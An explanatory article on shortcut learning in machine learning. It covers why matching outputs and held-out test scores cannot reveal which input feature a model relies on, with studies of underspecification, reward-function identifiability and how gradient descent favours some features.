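# Shortcut learning: why a model's outputs do not show which feature it relies on

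## What a shortcut is and what an overseer can see

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model or an animal gives the right answers by using a property of its input other than the intended one. As long as the two properties occur together, the answers are the same whichever one it uses, so people who judge it only by its answers can't detect the shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that learned to navigate a complex maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. The researchers eventually found that the rats were telling the paints apart by smell, not sight. Once the researchers controlled for odour, the rats could no longer distinguish the colours. The story is an anecdote, not a published experiment. Nicholas Rawlins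 told it to one of the paper's authors in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019. *Shortcuts* (2020), a magazine version written by three of the same authors for The Gradient, places the maze in a laboratory at the University of Oxford.

Colour and odour are both *features* in this story, properties of the input that a learner can use to decide its output. Colour was the *intended feature*, the one the task's designers wanted the learner to use. Odour was a *shortcut*, an unintended feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used. The researchers were the *overseers*. An overseer is any person, team or automated process that judges whether a model behaves as intended. Odour was also an *unseen factor*, a feature that the learner can use but its overseers do not observe.

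### Training and the held-out test

A model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers. To train one, developers collect examples, each an input paired with the answer they want, and an optimisation algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers to reduce the model's error on those examples. The developers hardly ever specify how to reach the answers, and for most interesting tasks they could not. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the algorithm finds. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels. People mostly photograph cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so the colour of the ground, green or yellow, predicts the label nearly as well as the animal does, and the label "cow" does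 not indicate which part of the picture it refers to.

The usual check on a trained model is the held-out test. Developers split their data at random, train on one part and measure the error on the other. Both parts then come from the same *training distribution*, meaning the range of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the examples come. For a model $f$ and $n$ held-out examples with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, the test error is

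$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ scores how far an output is from the correct answer. This average estimates the expected error, the average the model would reach over an endless supply of inputs from the same distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together make the estimate sound: the test examples are independent of the model (nobody trained on them), they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.

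That result is strong enough to rule out a model that has merely memorised its examples. But the formula uses only the model's output and the correct answer, not how the model got from $x_i$ to $f(x_i)$. The three conditions also don't support conclusions about other data, or about the broader ability that the test is supposed to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat these as separate inferences, each with its own conditions. Performance can drop substantially even when the new data look much like the old. They cite a team that rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by imitating the original collection procedure. Models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new pictures, although their ranking held. The team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the pictures were collected, so it doesn't prove that the models were using shortcuts, but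 it does suggest that a small change in the data can be enough to take them outside what a held-out score covers.

### Rules that fit, rules that pass, rules that work

Geirhos and colleagues sort *decision rules*, the relations between input and output that a model might implement, into nested sets. They illustrate this with a toy problem in which a network must classify small images as showing a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

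The outermost set contains every possible rule, and most of them are useless. For example, "answer 'star' if any pixel is white" fails because moons have white pixels too. A smaller set contains the rules that classify the training images correctly. Some of these overfit, meaning they succeed on the training images but fail on new ones of the same kind, and the held-out test is meant to eliminate them. The rules that pass this test form a still smaller set. In the toy problem, it has at least three members: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. The innermost set contains the rules the designers wanted, which also work under the other conditions they care about. If they want the network to recognise a star of any size anywhere in the picture, only the shape rule works.

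Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on these images. It did very well on held-out images but fell to chance accuracy when location no longer predicted category, because it had been relying on location.

Suppose one model in the toy problem classifies images by shape and another by location. They give the same output on every image from the training distribution, so they are *behaviourally identical* on that distribution, and comparing their answers there cannot tell them apart. A star at the top left is a *disambiguating input* because the shape model answers "star" and the location model answers "moon". *Reliance* is the degree to which changing a feature, with all else held fixed, changes the output. If moving a star from the top right to the top left changes a model's answer, that model relies on location. Comparing models' answers and changing one feature at a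 time are both *output-level checks*, tests that use only inputs and the model's outputs on them. Such a check can expose a shortcut provided that somebody has thought of the right input.

Robotics researchers now build such inputs on purpose. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that act on camera images and a verbal instruction. If each instruction in the training data comes with its own irrelevant visual cue, the robot's controller can ignore the instruction and follow the cue. The test gives instruction A in the scene that was paired with instruction B and measures how often the robot attempts task B.

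There is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part must carry information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, but no such extra information during deployment. This definition fits cases where the intended feature is noisy and the shortcut fills in what it misses. It does not fit the stars and moons example, where the network relied on location even though shape alone settles the answer and location adds nothing. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a wider definition. It calls a correlation spurious if it ties the answer to a feature that is not relevant to the intended task, however strong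 the tie, and says a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The wider definition serves an overseer better because it covers cases where two features overlap perfectly, which is when a held-out test reveals least.

### Four ways a factor escapes notice

Some factors go unseen because nobody recorded them. A digital photograph contains faint traces of the camera that took it, but the camera's name is stored in separate metadata, the Exif tags, which most image datasets leave out. An overseer who has only the pictures and labels therefore can't check whether a model's answers vary with the camera. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 visual encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They masked 95 per cent of each picture, so that very little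 of its subject remained, and trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's numbers. The classifier was right more than 20 per cent of the time for every encoder trained to match images with text, and more than 30 per cent for some, compared with 11 per cent by chance. This showed that the numbers contain information about the camera, but not that the information affects other tasks. A second experiment showed that it does. When the task was to find another photograph of the same object, encoders did worse if the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query.

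Other factors are in the data, and may even be recorded somewhere, but people cannot perceive them in the input. Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, reports that its researchers found an algorithm could learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Other shortcuts rely on features that anyone could have seen but nobody checked. *Navigating Shortcuts* mentions image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags embedded in the pictures. A pneumonia model recognised hospitals partly by a metal token visible on the scans. Such features are easy to overlook in large datasets. Developers of language models assemble the data for the later stages of training from many sources, each with its own purpose, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) warns that nobody may audit the whole.

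Sometimes the feature a learner relies on is a fact about the overseer. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) reports tests in which the horse was shown numbers on cards. Hans answered 98 per cent correctly when the questioner knew the number, and 8 per cent when nobody present could see the card. With large blinders on, he answered 89 per cent correctly if he could see the questioner and 6 per cent if he could not. The cue turned out to be a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the number they expected. Ordinary questioning could not have shown that Hans was tracking the questioner's expectation, because a questioner who knows the answer expects the right one. A similar problem arises in machine learning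 wherever a *grader*, a person or program, gives the scores that serve as reward in training. "What the grader will mark as correct" and "what is true" are two features that agree as long as the grader is right.

These categories overlap. Pfungst writes that onlookers who did not know about the head movements never noticed them, however closely they watched, so Hans's cue was also close to imperceptible. The paint in the maze could count as imperceptible or merely unchecked, depending on whether a person could have smelled the difference between the paints, which is unclear from the story.

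### A shortcut relative to what?

An unseen factor is not necessarily a fault, because whether it is a shortcut depends on the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of a model that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds by looking at the background. With the same model and pictures, the background is a shortcut if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but it is the relevant feature if the task is to classify the bird by habitat. In the habitat task, the plumage would mislead.

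Researchers also differ in why they call a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and recorded the reasons given in each. The most common, in 44 per cent of papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (36 per cent), that it was harmful (28 per cent), and that a human would not have used it (18 per cent). A paper could give several reasons. Only 4 per cent cited a lack of causation, which is what "spurious" means in statistics. The causal test would be a poor guide anyway, because a correlation that isn't causal can still support good predictions. Bright nights do not cause big tides, but both follow the phase of the moon, so a model that forecast tides from the brightness of the night sky might do fairly well indefinitely.

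The complaint about new data is the closest to the definition of a shortcut given above. But no rule works on every conceivable distribution, so "everywhere the model will be used" is meaningful only if researchers specify where that is, and Bell and Wang find that they rarely do.

Difference from human judgement seems to be the weakest of the four grounds, at least where a model is meant to do better than people.

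[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "Unlikeness to human judgement is the weakest of the four grounds, at least where the point of a model is to do better than people."]

Geirhos and colleagues make the same allowance for medical and safety-critical uses, where designers may want a model to outperform people. The designers may then be hoping that the model finds a factor people had missed. Camera traces may also be useful. Ramos and colleagues presume that the sensitivity to these traces that distracts an encoder from the subject of a photograph also helps such encoders detect deepfakes. For that task, the traces would be the intended feature.

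## Why equal outputs do not identify the feature

In the stars and moons example, an overseer who has only images from the training distribution cannot tell the shape network from the location network by scoring their answers more carefully, because both networks give the same answers on those images. Weaker versions of this argument apply to the cases overseers usually face, where two models agree on most inputs but not all.

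### The argument step by step

Let $P$ be the training distribution, and let $f$ and $g$ be two models that are behaviourally identical on it, so that $f(x) = g(x)$ for every input $x$ that $P$ can produce. An overseer draws inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $P$, obtains the correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, runs a model on the inputs and reaches a verdict. The verdict might be an accuracy score, a table of error rates by subgroup, or the opinion of experts who read every output. In each case it depends only on the record

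$$D_f = \big\{(x_1, y_1, f(x_1)), \dots, (x_n, y_n, f(x_n))\big\}.$$

The outputs match on every input, so the two records are identical ($D_f = D_g$) and lead to the same verdict. If the check involves chance, for example because the experts read a random selection, each verdict has the same probability for both models. So if $f$ relies on the intended feature and $g$ on a shortcut, no check of this kind is more likely to pass one than the other.

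This argument holds regardless of the number of inputs or how clever the check is. A test set ten times as large still would not identify the feature the model relies on if it came from the same distribution.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the error this problem causes. A learner observes a system and must then predict what the system will do after an *intervention*, meaning that somebody sets one of its variables by hand. Several candidate descriptions of the system may fit everything the learner has seen. If the two that disagree most do so on a share $d$ of possible interventions, no prediction rule can be close to both, and its expected error is at least $d/2$ for at least one of them. The bound depends on which combinations of values have appeared in the data, not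 on how often, so further observations of the same combinations do not change it.

### Models that disagree now and then

Real models seldom agree everywhere. Suppose two models disagree on a fraction $e$ of the inputs from $P$. A random draw misses the disagreement with probability $1 - e$, so $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

For $e = 0.001$, a test on 1,000 inputs has a 37 per cent chance of showing no disagreement. Seeing at least one disagreement with 95 per cent probability requires 2,995 inputs, or roughly $3/e$.

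A disagreement this rare would hardly matter if it stayed rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers what happens when it does not. One of the examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, sold to someone who lives where it snows constantly. Let the troublesome inputs make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test distribution and a larger fraction $\delta$ of the inputs in use, and let $L$ be the extra loss an unsafe model incurs on them. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the loss in use from $m$ random test inputs has, for either the safe or the unsafe model, an expected error of at least

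$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.5$, $L = 1$ and 1,000 test inputs, this is about 0.046. With 10,000 test inputs it is practically zero. The sampling version of the argument is weaker than the exact one because an overseer can overcome it by running enough tests.

Srivastava also considers an overseer who chooses each input based on earlier outputs. If the troublesome inputs are scattered without a pattern, this doesn't help, because the chance that at least one of $m$ chosen inputs is troublesome is still at most $m\varepsilon$. This is a worst case constructed for the proof, and most known shortcuts do have a pattern. Someone who suspects that a network relies on location, for example, can make a conflicting image on the first try.

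In practice, counting disagreements requires two models, and an overseer usually has one model and a list of correct answers. The overseer can use those answers to mark each output right or wrong, but that may not be enough to identify the feature the model relies on.

### Equal accuracy with an unrecorded factor

Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs, and a shortcut conflicts with the intended feature on 100 of them. One model always follows the shortcut and gets those 100 wrong. Another follows the intended feature but is noisy, and gets 100 random inputs wrong. Both models are 99 per cent accurate.

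| | Errors on the 100 conflicting inputs | Errors on the other 9,900 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Noisy model | about 1 | about 99 | 100 |

An overseer who has recorded the factor can draw up this table and see that one model is always wrong when the shortcut misleads, but an overseer who hasn't recorded it sees only the last column. The two models disagree on about 198 inputs, but each is right on about half of those, so the comparison does not favour either. If the models are later used where the shortcut conflicts with the intended feature on half of all inputs, the shortcut model's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, while the noisy model's stays at 99.

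A standard check is to split a test set by some feature and compare performance across the parts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a stratified evaluation and applies it to a model that classifies skin conditions, using images sorted by skin type. The check requires a value of the feature for each image, but recording these values need not take much work. In the example above, looking up the factor for twenty randomly chosen errors would be plenty, because all twenty would be conflicting inputs for the shortcut model and probably none would be for the noisy one. It is harder to know which factor to look up. Reading through the errors may suggest it when the factor is visible, as when every misclassified star sits at the top left, but will not help when the factor is a camera trace that nobody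 can see.

### Why deliberate tests can fail too

An overseer can also build test inputs that fall outside the training distribution. The test must include an input for which relying on different features would produce different outputs, and an overseer who varies only the features they can name may never build one.

Rats in one experiment seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls but were smelling the paint. An experimenter who suspected them of memorising the turns could have rearranged the walls, and the rats would still have passed. Each colour would have kept its odour, so the equivalence argument also applies to the larger set of mazes. Tests that vary an irrelevant feature have a similar limit. If brightening a photograph doesn't change a model's answer, that counts against reliance on brightness but doesn't show whether the model relies on some other feature that the test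 didn't vary.

One kind of test can rule out a feature without identifying the shortcut. If the experimenter could change only the colour of the walls, perhaps with coloured light, a rat that relied on smell would behave as before, which would show that it was not using colour. But the experimenter has to assume that the change affected nothing else, including factors nobody has observed.

Khanzadeh and colleagues measured how badly a targeted test can go wrong. Their networks received three handwritten digits as input. The first digit, the pointer, determined whether the left or the right digit counted, and the network had to decide whether that digit was 5 or more. The ink ran from green for low digits to red for high ones, so a network could rely on shape or hue. The researchers' procedure keeps a list of candidate accounts of how a network works. It tries an intervention for which the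 remaining accounts predict different results, then discards those that predicted wrongly. When the remaining accounts predict the same result for every permitted intervention, the procedure certifies that they describe the network correctly.

In three of the networks, the researchers had added a second route for the pointer that bypassed the internal unit on which every candidate relied. Setting that unit by hand changed nothing, but the candidates all made the same prediction about its effect, so no disagreement prompted a test. When interventions on the unit were permitted and the range of edits was widest, 97 per cent of the runs ended with a false certificate. Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69 per cent of these false certificates. Probing at random from the start, regardless of where the candidates disagreed, ruled out every candidate in 97 per cent of runs.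 Random probing took far more interventions in the ordinary cases, but an overseer who suspects that the list of candidates is incomplete has good reason to set aside some interventions for it.

### What happened when researchers trained the same model many times

Models with equal scores could rely on different features. To test whether they do in practice, researchers have mostly repeated the same training with different random choices.

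McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out examples from the usual dataset. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that answer "it follows" whenever the two sentences use the same words. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second and guessing would give 50 per cent.

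Even the best copy got a third of these easy pairs wrong, so the copies did not divide neatly into those that had learned grammar and those that had learned to match words. The copies also varied mostly in one of the six main categories of HANS and performed fairly consistently on the other five. Still, the standard score did not reveal a difference this large.

D'Amour and colleagues gave this phenomenon its usual name, calling a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many models with about the same held-out error. They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut carries information that the intended feature lacks. For example, surgeons draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions based on knowledge that may not be in the image, so a model needs the marks to get the best possible score. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the intended feature would score as well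 as one that uses the shortcut, but the pipeline may still return the latter.

Their simplest illustration is a model of an epidemic. The number of infected people $I$ in a population of size $N$, of whom $S$ are still susceptible, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early on almost everyone is susceptible, so $S \approx N$ and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early data determine only this difference. With time in days, the values $\beta = 0.5$, $D = 5$ and the values $\beta = 0.4$, $D = 10$ both give 0.3, and hence the same early curve. But the peak is about 23 per cent of the population infected at once in one case and about 40 per cent in the other. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart, and the fit their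 algorithm returned depended on the value of $D$ from which it started.

One of their larger cases concerns gender stereotypes. The team trained five BERT models from scratch and fine-tuned each twenty times to decide which person a pronoun refers to. The resulting 100 models had accuracies between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which grammar determines the answer and one of the two people is identified by a profession. For each model, they measured how much the pronoun's gender shifted its answer for each profession, and correlated these shifts with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. It was almost unrelated to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08, with a confidence interval that includes zero), so picking the most accurate model would not have been a way to pick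 the least stereotyped one.

In another case, a team used the health records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to train models that predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The team trained fifteen models, with five random seeds for each of three types of network, and they scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a standard measure. The team then tested how far the models relied on hospital routine, such as the hour at which staff order a blood test, instead of on the patient's physiology. They shifted each patient's records to a different time of day, and in a further test also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance became worse and more varied. Two networks that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of their flipped decisions were at different points in the patients' records. In a preliminary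 experiment, a model trained without the time stamps did equally well on held-out data, so the reliance on time of day seems to have been unnecessary.

These studies have two limits. First, the models had equal scores but different outputs. McCoy's copies agreed with each other on 93.1 per cent of the standard examples on average, and two image classifiers in D'Amour's study, trained identically apart from the seed, disagreed on 16 per cent of the standard test images. An overseer who compared two such models could have seen that they differed, but not that one relied more on word overlap. Second, the studies show that ordinary training does not determine which feature a model relies on, but they show this only for factors that somebody had thought of. The team could change the hour of a blood test, for example, because it was in the records.

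In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several models on the same data, using one penalty to push them to respond to different changes in the input and another to keep them sensitive to changes that occur in natural images. On a task of answering questions about pictures, three models gave identical answers on most training and validation data, while heat maps suggested that they relied on different parts of the picture. Their outputs matched more closely than those of the models trained with different random seeds. Because the penalties forced the models to differ, the result shows that the data allow such models, but not that ordinary training would find them.

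*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies these findings to medical imaging, where papers often claim that one model beats another. Because two copies of the same model can differ by chance, it adds the variation between seeds to the statistical comparison, which raises the amount of evidence needed to claim superiority. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on up to 60,000 images of the coloured digits in which hue followed size. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks departed from the shape rule in 26 per cent of cases. The hue rule departs from the shape rule equally often, so the networks had learned hue.

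### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

The same problem arises when an overseer wants to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers usually represent a goal as a *reward function* $R$, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. In reward learning, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour or people's comparisons between behaviours.

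*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how much of the reward function a learner could determine from unlimited reward-learning data. It treats a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns what the learner sees. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can separate $R_1$ from $R_2$. The paper also proves that nothing computed from the data can separate them either, which is the general form of the equivalence argument.

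Some of the ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*, a transformation known since 1999. Choose any bounded function $\Phi$ of the agent's situation, and let

$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The agent seems to receive a bonus for reaching states where $\Phi$ is high. But each bonus cancels against the deduction at the next step, and over a whole history that starts in $s_0$ the added terms come to

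$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

This doesn't depend on anything the agent does, so the same policies are optimal under both rewards. The ambiguity remains even if the agent makes mistakes. Researchers often model such an agent as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that it chooses better actions more often, in proportion to an exponential of how much better they are. Its choice frequencies therefore reflect how much better some actions are than others, as well as their order. But shaping leaves those differences unchanged, so the frequencies are also the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general rule that data from Boltzmann-rational policies cannot distinguish between two rewards that produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy.

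Another source of ambiguity is closer to shortcut learning. If a step is impossible in the environment where an agent was observed, the reward for that step can take any value without affecting the agent's behaviour there. Two agents can therefore behave identically in that environment even if their reward functions assign very different rewards to the step. They may behave differently in a new environment where the step is possible.

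Some ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues compare what the data leave undetermined with what the user needs to know. If the user only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward is sufficient. Similarly, a shortcut does not reduce accuracy while the inputs come from the training distribution.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) addresses the case where the remaining ambiguity matters. It starts from the *feasible set*, all the reward functions that fit the feedback received so far. Further feedback can shrink this set but never enlarge it. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the true reward. They propose making the choice whose worst outcome across the set is least bad. Suppose the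 user wants to know how much better one course of action is than another, and the feasible rewards imply answers from 0.2 to 1.0. Answering 0.6 risks an error of at most 0.4, but an arbitrary pick could be off by 0.8. The figure of 0.4 also measures how uninformative the feedback is for this purpose. If it is too large, the user needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set.

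### Is this just the problem of induction?

One might object that the equivalence argument would cast doubt on every generalization, because any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Given some future time $t$, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two hypotheses conflict about emeralds that nobody examines before $t$. Yet nobody doubts that emeralds are green for this reason, and one might argue that a similar argument gives no reason to doubt a model with an excellent test score.

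The logic is the same, but the two cases differ in what people know besides the evidence. Goodman's answer was that "green" is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions, whereas they have never used "grue". There is no comparable record for the features a neural network might use. Location is a natural feature for a network to learn, and the star-and-moon network learned it. With the coloured digits, training favoured hue over shape. Unlike "grue", these rival features arise in practice, and a preference for the intended feature that seems obvious to a person may have no counterpart in training.

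A trained model is also easier to investigate than the emeralds. Nobody can examine a later emerald before $t$, but an overseer can often construct an input today that shows which feature the model relies on. This fails if the model's behaviour depends on something the overseer cannot reproduce, such as a condition that holds only when the model is in use. That case would closely resemble "grue", and it is the kind Srivastava's bounds describe.

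So the objection restricts the conclusion but doesn't defeat the argument. Overseers can have good grounds for believing that a model uses the intended feature, but those grounds have to include something besides its outputs on the training distribution.

### What breaks the argument

New inputs are the most direct addition. The argument assumes that every input comes from a distribution on which the two models agree, and a single disambiguating input removes that assumption. Such inputs can help in both training and testing. When Khanzadeh and colleagues gave one digit in ten a random hue in the training images, the networks' error on edited digits fell to 3 per cent as the amount of data grew. In testing, their procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify a network's behaviour for moderate changes of hue. All 1,728 certificates were correct in the runs where the true account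 was among the candidates. The certificates do not cover larger edits, and the bypassed unit showed how much their correctness depends on the list of candidates.

Data from several environments can help even if nobody has identified the shortcut. Suppose a mark on a scan agrees with the diagnosis in 99 per cent of cases at one hospital and in 80 per cent at another. A model that follows the mark will have those two accuracies, while a model that follows the disease should do about equally well at both, provided the cases are equally hard. The overseer needs to know only which hospital each scan came from. But if the mark agrees with the diagnosis equally often at both hospitals, the overseer cannot tell the two models apart this way. Teney and colleagues list multiple environments among the kinds of data that can resolve the ambiguity left by a single distribution, along with counterfactual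 examples (pairs of inputs that differ in one respect) and data whose distribution changes over time. Skalse and colleagues note that observing behaviour across several tasks similarly reduces ambiguity about rewards.

The argument also fails when researchers can look inside the models, because two networks can compute the same outputs by different means. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up to the 100 BERT copies, in which researchers tested which copies they could turn into one another by gradually changing the weights without the error rising. This split the copies into essentially the same two groups as their performance on the word-overlap test. The weights therefore contained information that the standard scores did not. The researchers still needed the word-overlap test to learn which group was which,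 and it is also difficult to tell features apart by looking inside a model.

Finally, an overseer may have prior knowledge of the task, such as that shape matters more than background for naming birds, or that colour is a sensible guide to traffic signs. Developers can build such knowledge into the model, as *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) does with doctors' expectations about how a prostate cancer model should behave. An overseer may also know about the training process. If a procedure reliably favoured shape over location whenever both fitted the data, a high held-out score would be good evidence of reliance on shape. The preference would have to be strong, though. McCoy's 100 copies all came from one procedure, yet their accuracy on the swapped sentences ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

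## How training settles on one feature among several that fit

When several features fit the training data equally well, training still produces a model that relies on some more than others. In a very small model, one can calculate which ones.

### A case worked by hand

Suppose a program has already reduced each star-or-moon image to two numbers, one for location and one for shape. Both are positive for stars and negative for moons, and in the training data they always agree. But location runs on a larger scale, so a star is $(3, 1)$ and a moon is $(-3, -1)$. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

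$$\text{output} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2.$$

The target output is $1$ on stars and $-1$ on moons. Any weights with $3w_1 + w_2 = 1$ produce these outputs exactly. The pair $(1/3, 0)$ uses only location, and $(0, 1)$ uses only shape.

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The step for a weight is proportional to the number it multiplies, so $w_1$ always moves three times as far as $w_2$. If both start at zero, they stay in the ratio 3:1 and training ends at $(0.3, 0.1)$. On a star, location then contributes $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ to the output and shape contributes $0.1$. Location contributes nine times as much because the factor of three enters twice, once in the weight and once in the number it multiplies. On a moon in a star's location, the output is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the classifier labels the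 moon a star.

The two features are equally informative, and the difference in scale could come from an arbitrary choice of units. If the developers had divided the location number by three, both features would have had equal influence.

The starting weights also affect which feature the classifier relies on. Training can only move the weights along the direction $(3, 1)$, so their component perpendicular to it never changes. Weights that start at $(-0.2, 0.6)$ give an output of zero on every training image, just as $(0, 0)$ does, but they end at $(0.1, 0.7)$. Location now contributes 0.3 and shape 0.7, so the classifier follows shape, even though the data and the final score are the same as before.

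Extra layers can make the outcome much more lopsided. If each feature passes through two weights in succession, its effective weight is their product, and each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. Small weights then grow exponentially, at a rate set by the feature's scale. Because location's scale is three times shape's, shape's effective weight has grown only tenfold by the time location's has grown a thousandfold. If both started at the same small value, location's effective weight is now 100 times shape's, and its larger scale brings its contribution to about 300 times shape's.

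### Predictivity and availability

Real features usually conflict on some examples, and then one of them fits the data better than the others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which feature a model relies on: *predictivity*, how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability*, how easily the model can extract the feature from the input and use it.

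In a linear model, availability mostly affects learning speed. Suppose shape is always right and location is right nine times in ten, with the same scales as before. Only one pair of weights now fits perfectly, 0 for location and 1 for shape, and gradient descent eventually reaches it. But the weights first move quickly to a point where location contributes about 0.77 and shape about 0.07, and then correct about 29 times more slowly. If training stops early, the model therefore still relies on location.

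Hermann and colleagues found that when the features were only partly correlated, linear models were close to unbiased but networks with a hidden layer were not. They generated artificial datasets with an intended feature that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that was right equally often or less. They embedded both features in inputs of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. They trained each model on 3,200 examples and tested it on 900 inputs that covered the combinations of the two features evenly, including those in which the features conflict. They measured bias, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, as how much more the model's answers followed the shortcut than the statistically best classifier's answers did. They compared against this classifier because a good classifier should make some use of a shortcut that carries information.

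When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one example. The bias grew with the number of layers. A single hidden layer was enough to cause it if the layer's units were nonlinear, meaning their output is not proportional to their input. For very wide two-layer networks, the team proved that linear units do not produce an availability bias, but that ReLUs, a common type of nonlinear unit, do. The proof uses several approximations, including the assumption that the features vary little within each class.

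The same thing happened with pictures. Each contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape was one of the two features. The researchers varied the sizes of the shapes. ResNet-18, a standard image network, tended to rely on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was the less reliable of the two. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why image models so often rely on the background, which usually covers more of a photograph than the animal does.

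### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Features of the same size can also differ in how much computation they require. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple functions of the input before complicated ones, or instead of them. Suppose one feature is the brightness of a single pixel, and another is whether two other pixels match, with each pixel black or white equally often. The single pixel correlates with the label, so a small change in its weight reduces the error at once. Neither of the other two pixels correlates with the label by itself, so the network has to combine them in a hidden unit to use them. At the start of training, small changes to the weights that would combine them reduce the error very little.

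In 2020 experiments by Hermann and Lampinen, which Hermann and colleagues summarise, some models relied on a feature linearly related to the label even though a nonlinearly related feature was more predictive. When two features were equally predictive, the models usually favoured the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network.

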